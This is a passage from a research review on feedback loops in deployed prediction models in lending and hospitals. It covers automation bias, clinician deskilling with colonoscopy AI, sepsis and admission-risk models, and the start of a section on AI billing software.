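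*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion. Its simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose characteristics come from a public dataset on adult incomes. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, and groups apply more often when they are wealthier or have had more approvals. The lender learns by trial and error. In the results below, it also takes account of how its decisions change who applies.

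| What the lender aims for | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit and equal approval rates for people who would repay | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |

Equal approval rates did little because the lender achieved them early and then went back to pursuing profit. Men started out wealthier than women, applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. Women gradually stopped applying, and the share of women who received a loan in each period, which had peaked at 5 to 7 percent, fell to 1.8 percent. A check on approval rates would have missed this decline because those rates include only people who apply.

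Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should aim for equal wealth. However, in their simulator a default costs the lender money but takes nothing from the borrower, and each person's risk of default stays fixed, so generous lending can hurt only the lender. In FairSense a default lowers the borrower's score, and this difference probably explains much of the disagreement over fairness rules. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that a simulation of people with damaged credit files should include the harm a default does to the borrower.

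Real loan records can't easily settle the question. Palit and colleagues explain that standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance rule. Researchers need to observe the same population repeatedly and under different policies to learn how applicants respond to a policy. A larger dataset of the same kind wouldn't help. Ten times as many LendingClub applications under the same rule would still include no loans to people with scores below 660.

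### Lending in order to learn

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants whom the model would reject. In the earlier two-group example, the bank could approve a random 5 percent of its self-employed applicants. It would make 50 loans a year, and about 45 borrowers would repay. After one year the bank would have good reason to doubt its prediction that only 80 percent would repay. But if it added the new loans to the old records without weighting them, the prediction would take four years to reach the 85 percent threshold. If it gave each new loan a weight of 20, because each borrower represents 20 applicants, the prediction would rise to 88 percent after one year. This weighting uses the same principle as Ensign and colleagues' correction for police patrols, but it also magnifies the effect of chance in such a small sample.

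Scarone and Baeza-Yates tested random approvals in experiments on three real datasets. Approving 2 to 5 percent of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, but the quality of the model's rejections improved when it approved some. A bank that judged the experiment by its usual accuracy measure would therefore probably cancel it.

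The cost was less trivial at Monedo, where two-thirds of the unscored borrowers fell behind. Assuming Kozodoi and colleagues' loan terms and that the lender recovers half of what defaulters owe, it would lose about $80 per loan, or nearly $160,000 on the whole sample. If the better decisions made possible by the sample were worth $21 a loan, the lender would recover its loss after about 7,500 ordinary loans. A large lender could easily justify this expense, but a small one might not. The calculation also leaves out the effect on borrowers. About 1,300 people fell at least three months behind on loans that Monedo made partly to collect data, and many of them would not otherwise have received a loan.

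Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose limiting the risk by controlling how often a lender approves applicants below its usual threshold and how far below it goes. For example, a bank that normally requires a score of 660 might approve a few applicants between 620 and 660 and nobody below 620. They prove that this can correct biased estimates if the scores in each group cluster around a single peak. The limit saves money, but the bank gets no direct evidence about applicants below it, who may include the people it has misjudged most.

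Yang and colleagues also suggest offering smaller loans, which cost less when they fail. But the lender learns more slowly, because someone who repays a small loan might still default on a large one. Small loans can also hurt borrowers. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues ran a randomised study of a loan designed to improve people's credit scores. On average the loan had no effect on scores, and it caused some people to fall behind on existing debts. A lender that used such loans to test applicants could make some of them worse borrowers.

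Experimenting with loan approvals may also conflict with fair-lending law. Palit and colleagues argue that measuring long-term harm to a protected group would require using lending rules that researchers expect to fail, and that this would be unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations. They don't cite a specific regulation, and their argument applies most clearly to a bank that deliberately tests a harmful policy on one group. Approving a random sample of all rejected applicants seems easier to defend, because it only gives people loans they would otherwise not have had. Experimenting more with one racial group than another would be much harder to defend. Not experimenting also carries a legal risk, because biased data could, as Yang and colleagues warn, lead a lender to inadvertently violate the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

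Kozodoi and colleagues know of only one earlier group of studies with data like Monedo's, by John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas. Monedo's experiment shows how misleading a test on accepted borrowers can be, but not how the error would have changed over repeated retrainings. To measure that, a lender would have to spend several years retraining one model with random approvals and another without them, and no lender appears to have published such a comparison.

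## Experiments on people who work with AI advice

The simulations of hospital and lending loops mostly assume that the people who act on predictions don't change over time, so a simulated doctor trusts the score as much in the fifth year as in the first. But real doctors learn from the tools they use. If their judgement moves closer to the model's predictions, they may follow those predictions more closely and notice fewer mistakes, which would change the strength of the loop.

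### Learning a bias from an AI

The most direct evidence comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when the figure was 57 percent, before it fell to 52 percent as people got used to the task.

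Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 percent of new sets of faces as more sad. It exaggerated the participants' bias because their answers were unreliable. Participants were right only 63 percent of the time, so the faces were a poor guide to their answers, and the network predicted those answers better by favouring the more common one. In an extreme version, the researchers gave the network random labels, 53 percent of them "more sad", and it chose "more sad" every time. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3 percent bias, the network's bias was also 3 percent. Doctors' recorded judgements are often inconsistent too, so a model trained on them could enlarge a small shared error.

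The network was right 66 percent of the time, slightly more often than the people who had supplied its training data, but it was also much more biased than they were. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have rated the network above them.

Another 50 people then did 300 trials with the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs, which they did in 33 percent of disagreements. More importantly, their first answers shifted over time. They had chosen "more sad" half the time in practice trials without the network, but chose it 51 percent of the time in the first 50 trials with the network and 61 percent in the last 50.

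Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. The bias did not grow, and participants changed their minds in only 11 percent of disagreements. But the human advisers were also less biased than the network, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of believing that it came from an AI. The researchers therefore misled two further groups of 50 about the source of the advice.

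| Source of the advice | What participants were told | "More sad" in the first 50 trials (percent) | "More sad" in the last 50 trials (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7 | 61.4 |
| AI | Another person | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| People | AI | 49.0 | 54.6 |
| People | Another person | No significant change; 51.5 on average | No significant change; 51.5 on average |

People learned more from the network's stronger bias, and they also learned more from either source when they thought it was an AI.

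People also misjudged how much an algorithm had influenced them. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct figure and another overstated it by about 25 points on average. The accurate algorithm improved people's estimates and the biased one pushed them upwards. Glickman and Sharot found that these effects were equal in size relative to where people started, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more.

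The shift in the dots experiment was small. Participants' estimates were 0.6 points too high at the start and 2.7 points too high with the biased algorithm. In a longer version with 50 people, their bias reached about 5 points, still only a fifth of the algorithm's.

Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but in the faces experiment they tested its two halves separately. People's answers biased the network, which then biased other people. They didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

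A few hundred trials on a screen are also very different from years of medical practice. The participants were paid online volunteers with no expertise in the task and no patients to care for. They saw the network's answer but not the correct one, whereas doctors sometimes learn that a patient has come back sicker, which could protect them from a model's bias. But doctors may also see the same model's output every working day for years. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasts after people stop seeing the advice.

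### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy offers a test closer to real practice. AI tools mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Hospitals already track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After the launch, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the launch with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226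 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the tool caused this, the effect is large. But the study was observational, and a lot else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be because their initial rates were unusually high by chance.

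In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for the marks might search less thoroughly without them, but could presumably recover faster than one who had lost the ability to recognise polyps.

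Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate with the tool switched on, 25.3 percent, was also below the rate before the launch, although that difference could be due to chance. Loss of skill could explain both figures only if it outweighed the tool's help. A change in the patients would explain both more simply.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. Detection with the tool is 2.9 points higher than on days when it was off, but 3.1 points lower than before the launch. If using the tool made doctors worse without it, the benefit measured in a randomised trial where the same doctors work both ways would include making up for that decline. They suggest that this may have inflated the benefits reported in earlier trials.

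Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter about the study that doctors may be reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things, such as inspecting the whole bowel surface or deciding which growths matter. The Polish data are compatible with this, since the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study was too small to detect a modest fall in that number. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to the letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

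A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

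| Doctors | Before AI (percent) | With AI (percent) | After AI (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. After it was removed, neither group found polyps at a significantly different rate than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers tested the Polish doctors without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, so the loss there might be real but temporary.

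The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against loss of skill than it first appears. The tool didn't help the experienced doctors, who may have mostly ignored it and so kept searching for themselves. The confidence interval for this group also includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, and their ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

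In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. Over three years, however, doctors could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team concludes that studies differ too much in length, participants and method to settle the question.

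These studies don't establish whether the arrow from reliance to practice in a causal loop diagram of the sepsis alert should be positive or negative. It could be negative for experienced doctors who use a tool every other day and positive for trainees who learn from what the tool marks. The evidence that habits change quickly is better than the evidence that skill is permanently lost.

### When the advice is wrong

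Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's suggestions even when they're wrong. Unlike loss of skill, it can affect someone using a tool for the first time.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made participants about ten times as likely to make an accurate decision, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than without advice. According to the review, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and people defer more when the advice is hard to check.

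Whether advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it's right. Suppose doctors are right in 70 percent of cases without advice, 90 percent with correct advice and 40 percent with wrong advice. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the doctors will be right in 80 percent of cases. If it's right less than 60 percent of the time, they would do better without it. So if retraining made a model worse, its advice could start to lower the doctors' accuracy even if the doctors hadn't changed.

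Finding that break-even point requires comparing correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, but randomised trials have tended to compare only two of these. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that compared flawed and error-free recommendations from a language model. The doctors had already been trained to use such models. An earlier American trial of 50 doctors, which Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) review in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, compared access to GPT-4, now an old model, with ordinary reference sources. Average diagnostic scores were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

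Showing doctors the reasoning behind an AI recommendation may not stop a biased answer from influencing them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the answer was biased, their second attempt was usually no better than the first and sometimes worse. Seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not remove the effect. The physicians also tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so they apparently sensed a problem but could not correct it. The published odds ratio of 46 exaggerates the danger because it counts unchanged diagnoses together with worse ones. It is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to over 5,000.

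### Randomised trials of tools in use

A tool can change doctors' decisions without changing what happens to patients. Taj and colleagues found only six randomised trials of AI advice in general adult medicine, and the effects on decisions in these trials differed from the effects on patients.

In a US emergency department, researchers randomly assigned 598 patients with sepsis to standard care or to an AI warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the warning group and 3.0 hours in the standard care group. Over the following four weeks, patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for standard care. Much of this improvement may have come from the pharmacist's involvement rather than the warning itself.

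In a Taiwanese hospital, an AI that reads electrocardiograms alerted doctors to patients whose hearts were probably pumping poorly. Among 13,631 patients, new diagnoses of the condition rose from 1.1 to 1.5 percent, and high-risk patients saw a cardiologist more often. Deaths within 30 days did not change. Taj and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias because the researchers changed the main outcome after registering it.

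A larger Taiwanese trial, with 15,965 patients, tested a warning that a patient's electrocardiogram indicated a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. Most of the benefit was among patients the AI had marked as high-risk, who are the ones a warning should help, but Taj and colleagues treat the result cautiously for this reason.

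These trials also measured how much a warning changes, which simulations of hospital loops had to assume. In a Thai emergency department, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had an AI alert, compared with 60 percent under a conventional alert. Most of the prompt treatment would have happened anyway, and the AI alert made the difference for only about 8 patients in 100. In the larger Taiwanese trial, the death rate among high-risk patients was about 31 percent lower with the warning (confidence interval 10 to 47 percent). If developers retrained that model on the records of patients whose doctors had received warnings, roughly three in ten of the deaths it should have learned from would be missing. Vaid and colleagues simulated rates from 5 to 75 percent, so at least one real tool may fall well inside that range.

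The Taiwanese trial randomised individual patients, but only 39 doctors treated them, so the same doctors probably saw patients in both groups. If the warnings taught doctors to recognise dangerous electrocardiograms, patients in the comparison group would have benefited too, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. If doctors became less attentive when no warning appeared, the trial would overstate the effect. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the colonoscopy trials did so for this reason. Assigning each hospital or team to a single arm avoids most of this problem.

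### The reviewer as a check on the model

Banks and hospitals often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes, and some laws require one. This check works only if the reviewer and the model make different mistakes.

Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases. A new reviewer catches 60 of the errors and never overrules a correct decision. After a year of working with the model, the same reviewer catches only 30. Missed errors have risen from 40 to 70, but agreement between reviewer and model has also risen, from 94 to 97 percent, so a manager could easily conclude that the model had improved. If the developers use the reviewer's decisions as training data, the 30 extra errors will enter the next model as correct answers.

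It is sensible in each case to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the model's, but this may not prevent this drift. Glickman and Sharot's participants gave their own answer first on every trial and still became more biased. Asking reviewers whether the model has influenced them is also unlikely to help, because participants in the dots experiment were bad at judging this.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the tool switched off. In colonoscopy, this is the only way to see a decline in what doctors can find alone, because a polyp that both the doctor and the tool miss isn't recorded unless someone finds it later.

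Switching a tool off can also lead doctors to miss things it would have helped them find. Going by the Norwegian figures, the less experienced doctors might find polyps in three to eight fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies they do without AI. A hospital could have them do some of that practice on recorded examinations instead. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so switching it off would probably make little or no difference to how many they find.

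## What deployed hospital models show

Scotland has a prediction model that covers almost the whole country, and doctors have used it for so long that its developers are replacing it. Models like this are the best place to look for a feedback loop.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores and plan extra care for those at high risk. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13 and ran without an update for the next ten years.

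Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 of SPARRA from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Doctors could see version 3 scores throughout those years, so the records include the effects of their responses, which creates the same bias as in the retrained sepsis alert. Suppose version 3 estimates a 50 percent risk of emergency admission for people with certain illnesses, doctors arrange extra support, and only 40 percent are admitted. Version 4 would then estimate their risk at 40 percent, which could lead doctors to withdraw the support. Version 3 had much less of this problem, because earlier SPARRA scores covered less than 30 percent of the population.

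Version 4 estimates the risk that remains after doctors have seen version 3 and acted on it, so ideally doctors would act on version 3 first and then look at version 4. Liley and colleagues consider this impractical and propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which makes the score slightly less accurate on existing records. The people in the example would keep their 50 percent score, but they would also keep it if a new drug had lowered their risk. The records used to train version 5 would also contain the effects of both earlier versions.

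On existing records, version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. The 50,000 people ranked highest by version 4 included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission than the 50,000 ranked highest by version 3. Some of this advantage could come from the feedback loop. If doctors prevented admissions among people with high version 3 scores, version 3 would look less accurate than it was, while version 4 was trained on records that already reflected those prevented admissions.

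Nobody knows how large that effect is. Liley and colleagues say they can't observe how the health system would behave without version 3, because doctors all over Scotland could use it. They assume, from earlier research, that about 20 percent of emergency admissions are avoidable. If that holds for high-risk patients, the example's fall from 50 to 40 percent is about the largest that perfect use of the score could produce.

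They also trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant decline in its AUC over the following years. This is good evidence against rapid drift, but not against a feedback loop. Doctors had version 3 throughout, so a steady influence on admissions would not have appeared as a change.

### Epic's sepsis model and the doctor's own suspicion

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, supplies hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version appeared in 2018 and the second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025.

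A sepsis model can look accurate because it picks up what doctors already suspect. A doctor who is worried about sepsis may order a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics. The orders and results enter the record, and the model's next score may rise. An evaluation that includes this score counts it as a successful prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers therefore repeat the evaluation using only scores from before the first order. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which this restriction reduced the AUC of the first version of one sepsis model from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

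Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. Staff did not see the model's scores during the test. Hospitals and researchers define sepsis in several ways, so the team used three definitions.

| Definition | Main use | AUC, all scores | AUC, only scores before orders for cultures and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 0.94 | Slightly lower |
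| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research, and training this model | 0.89 | No fall |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 0.85 | No fall |

When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order, the model's AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They still conclude that excluding later scores did not make the model significantly worse under any definition of sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

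But the doctors' suspicion may not explain the whole fall. Average precision, roughly the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the remaining patients were sicker overall. Patients who resemble each other are also harder to rank. Even with every score included, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

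There is no loop in a silent test, because doctors don't see the scores that their decisions affect. Once a hospital turns the alerts on, the tests they prompt can raise the next score, which is the feature loop described earlier. The alerts could also affect the diagnosis, because Sepsis-3 only counts patients who have had a culture and antibiotics. A patient who would have recovered unnoticed may be recorded as having sepsis because an alert led a doctor to treat them.

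Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version with live alerts, using 227,091 visits at four American health systems and the Sepsis-3 definition.

| Health system | AUC, scores before sepsis onset | AUC, scores before the first order for lactate, cultures or antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
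| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The first version's AUC at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have changed what doctors ordered and so inflated the second version's accuracy. They suggest the problem was small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the launch, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

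The second reason weakens the first, because if both versions affected doctors in the same way, switching between them would leave the sepsis rate unchanged even if the alerts had a large effect. The comparison may also favor the second version, because only that version was sending alerts during the study. Any orders those alerts prompted would tend to confirm its predictions and not the first version's. The developers had also adjusted the second version to each site's older records. If those records dated from the years of first-version alerts, the old model's effects were built into the new one, as happened with SPARRA version 4.

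Still, the inflation was probably small. In Dutta and colleagues' silent test, the AUC for the same definition was 0.89, well within the range from the live sites.

The evaluation method can matter much more. In another silent test, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. They first judged each stay by its highest score, using the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. They then checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and the AUC was 0.62. It fell to 0.53 when they also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, probably because early false alarms silenced later, useful ones. A hospital that changed its evaluation method or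 muting rule at launch could easily mistake the resulting change in AUC for an effect of the alerts on patients.

### When doctors respond to the alert

The strength of any loop depends on how often staff act on the model's output. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. By contrast, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89 percent of 31,591 alerts from TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins University. They evaluated 73 percent within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of all the alerts they evaluated.

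After adjusting for other differences between patients, the researchers found that patients with sepsis were 18.7 percent less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that they describe this as an association, not proof of cause. A slow response may mean that the ward was short of staff or overwhelmed, which could endanger patients with or without an alert. Sepsis with unusual symptoms may also take longer to confirm because it is harder to recognise, and it may be harder to treat for the same reason.

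*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a trial that showed reduced mortality, but Taj and colleagues classify it as non-randomised. The study compared two groups of patients who all had alerts but whose clinicians responded differently. The result therefore supports responding promptly to alerts, but it doesn't show how many of these patients would have died without TREWS.

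TREWS may also have a more direct feedback loop. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* says the system learns from clinicians' behaviour over time to improve later predictions. If it treats a dismissed alert as evidence that the patient didn't have sepsis, a type of case that doctors often overlook could gradually stop triggering alerts.

A staggered launch gives better evidence that a model can change outcomes, because researchers can compare patients treated with and without it. Taj and colleagues describe the Advance Alert Monitor, which predicts when patients on ordinary wards will deteriorate. Nurses reviewed its scores remotely, and 19 American hospitals adopted it at different times. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days among patients whose scores were high enough for an alert were 16 percent lower at hospitals using the system than at those still waiting for it. The hospitals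 may still have differed in other ways.

Death rates can also fall because an alert changes who gets a diagnosis. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of an alert based on Epic's model, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 percent. They warn that greater awareness may have led staff to detect milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and doctors then diagnose another 50 mild cases who all survive, the death rate falls from 20 to 13 percent even though the alert saved no one. A model retrained on those records would learn that sepsis had become less deadly.

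### Two studies of drift

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two live models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One, LACE+, predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For two and a half years, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no clear trend, but it may have started falling in the last year of the study. Davis and colleagues point out that a fall could mean either that care had improved or that the model had become inaccurate. The hospital used LACE+ mainly to judge the quality of its care, so the predictions may have had little effect on patients.

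The other model, VSAIL, predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. During its first year, staff needed to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136, just after the hospital extended the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was 22, so the jump did not mean the model had suddenly failed.

Davis and colleagues could identify this ordinary cause because they knew which patients belonged to the original group. They could not tell whether the small rise from 19 to 22 came from successful prevention, a change in the patients or chance. They write that researchers still need methods to distinguish a model's effects from other changes in the data.

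In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They trained the models on older records and tested them on later ones, covering four years at one hospital and three at the other. The AUCs stayed stable, but calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at one. At the community hospital, the share of patients who would have triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9 to 17.2 percent between 2018 and 2021, although the sepsis rate was almost the same in both years.

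The rise can't have come from staff responding to these alerts, because the study only simulated deployment. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the growing number of observations in patients' records probably caused it. The team had previously tested similar models in live use, so a model may have had some influence on the records. Even so, the study is a useful warning that ordinary changes in record-keeping can look like a feedback loop. In a live system, a manager might well blame the same rise on a feature loop, with alerts leading to more tests and more tests leading to more alerts.

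### Predictions that nobody acts on

Arguably, these field studies have not isolated a single complete loop, and many predictions change too little for one to matter. Predictions of missed appointments are the best example. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) discusses a review of 52 studies published since 2010 that predicted which patients would not turn up. Few of them tested ways to help those patients attend. Across four decades of research worldwide, the median rate of missed appointments has fallen by only a few percentage points per decade.

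A clinic that uses a model to predict missed appointments may not contact patients about the predictions. Flagel describes a large American health system that scored every appointment but left each department to decide what to do with the scores. Other clinics use the scores to book two patients into one slot. If nobody contacts the patient, the prediction is unlikely to change whether they attend.

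The effect can be substantial when staff act on predictions. In one randomised trial at an American primary care clinic, staff phoned patients whom a model had marked as likely to miss their appointments. These patients missed 22.8 percent of appointments, compared with 29.2 percent among similar patients who didn't get the extra calls. A model retrained on the patients who got the calls would underestimate their risk of missing an appointment without one by about a fifth. In many current deployments the loop is weak because clinics do little with the predictions, but it could become stronger as they start using them well.

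Flagel found only three studies in which a system learned from the results of its own messages or calls, including a trial with just 60 patients. The search was not systematic and may have missed others. One of the three covered a maternal health programme in India that used records of past calls to decide which women should get a call from health workers each week. In a field study of about 23,000 women, this method reduced the drop in engagement by roughly 30 percent compared with the control group.

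### What would count as a clean observation

Flagel's rule for such systems is that a loop "that acts on its own predictions must randomize how it acts." The same rule would let researchers observe a loop directly. A convincing study could have four steps:

1. Randomly choose some hospitals to see the model's predictions while it runs silently in the others, and record what staff do after each prediction.
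2. After a year or more, train one new model on records from the hospitals with predictions and another on records from the silent hospitals.
3. Test both on new patients in the silent hospitals. If the first model underestimates risk and the second does not, using the original model has altered its successor.
4. Put each new model into use at a different random set of hospitals, and compare how staff treat patients and what happens to them.

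An ageing population or a new drug would affect both groups of hospitals, so neither could easily explain a difference between the new models. The last step is necessary because an altered model may do no harm if doctors ignore it or would have treated the same patients anyway. None of the field studies above includes all four steps. SPARRA has a model trained on data that its predecessor affected, but no group of doctors who worked without the earlier scores. The phone-call trial has a proper comparison group, but nobody retrained the model on each group separately.

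Researchers could run a cheaper first test on existing trial data. The larger Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram warnings randomised nearly 16,000 patients, so they could train one model on patients whose doctors received warnings and another on patients whose doctors did not. If the groups were equal in size, there were about 290 deaths in the first and 340 in the second. That might be enough to compare the average risks the two models predict, but probably not to train a complex model from scratch. The two sets of records may also be too alike, because the same doctors treated both groups.

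## Hospital billing software against insurers' review software

American hospitals now use AI to find more diagnoses they can bill for, and insurers use it to challenge those bills. Billing software can change a patient's record and the price of their stay without changing their treatment, unlike the predictions in the hospital loops described so far, which change how doctors treat a patient.

### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

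After a patient leaves an American hospital, staff translate the medical notes into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. The codes place the stay in a diagnosis-related group, for which the insurer usually pays a set amount. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of these groups have tiers. A secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for the stay, can move the patient into a higher-paying tier because complications normally require more care. Payment for clinic visits also depends on their level, up to 5 for the most complex.

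Insurers check these decisions at two points. Before some treatments, they require approval, known as prior authorisation. After treatment, they review the claim, the hospital's request for payment, and may deny it or "downcode" it, paying for a simpler case than the hospital billed. The hospital can appeal.

Two kinds of AI tool now help produce claims. An ambient scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. Coding software scans the notes, test results and older records for diagnoses the hospital could bill. A busy doctor might not write down a mild anaemia that showed up in one blood test, but the software can flag it. *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* describes how vendors' advertising has moved from saving doctors time to raising revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one vendor that promises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician.

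### How the two sides escalate

Suppose an insurer pays two identical hospitals $1 million each. Hospital A buys software that raises its bills by 10 percent, and the insurer responds by reducing its payments to both hospitals until its total spending is back to $2 million. Hospital B then buys the same software.

| Stage | Hospital A receives | Hospital B receives | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
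| Before the software | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $2.00 million |
| A buys the software | $1.10 million | $1.00 million | $2.10 million |
| The insurer cuts all payments | $1.05 million | $0.95 million | $2.00 million |
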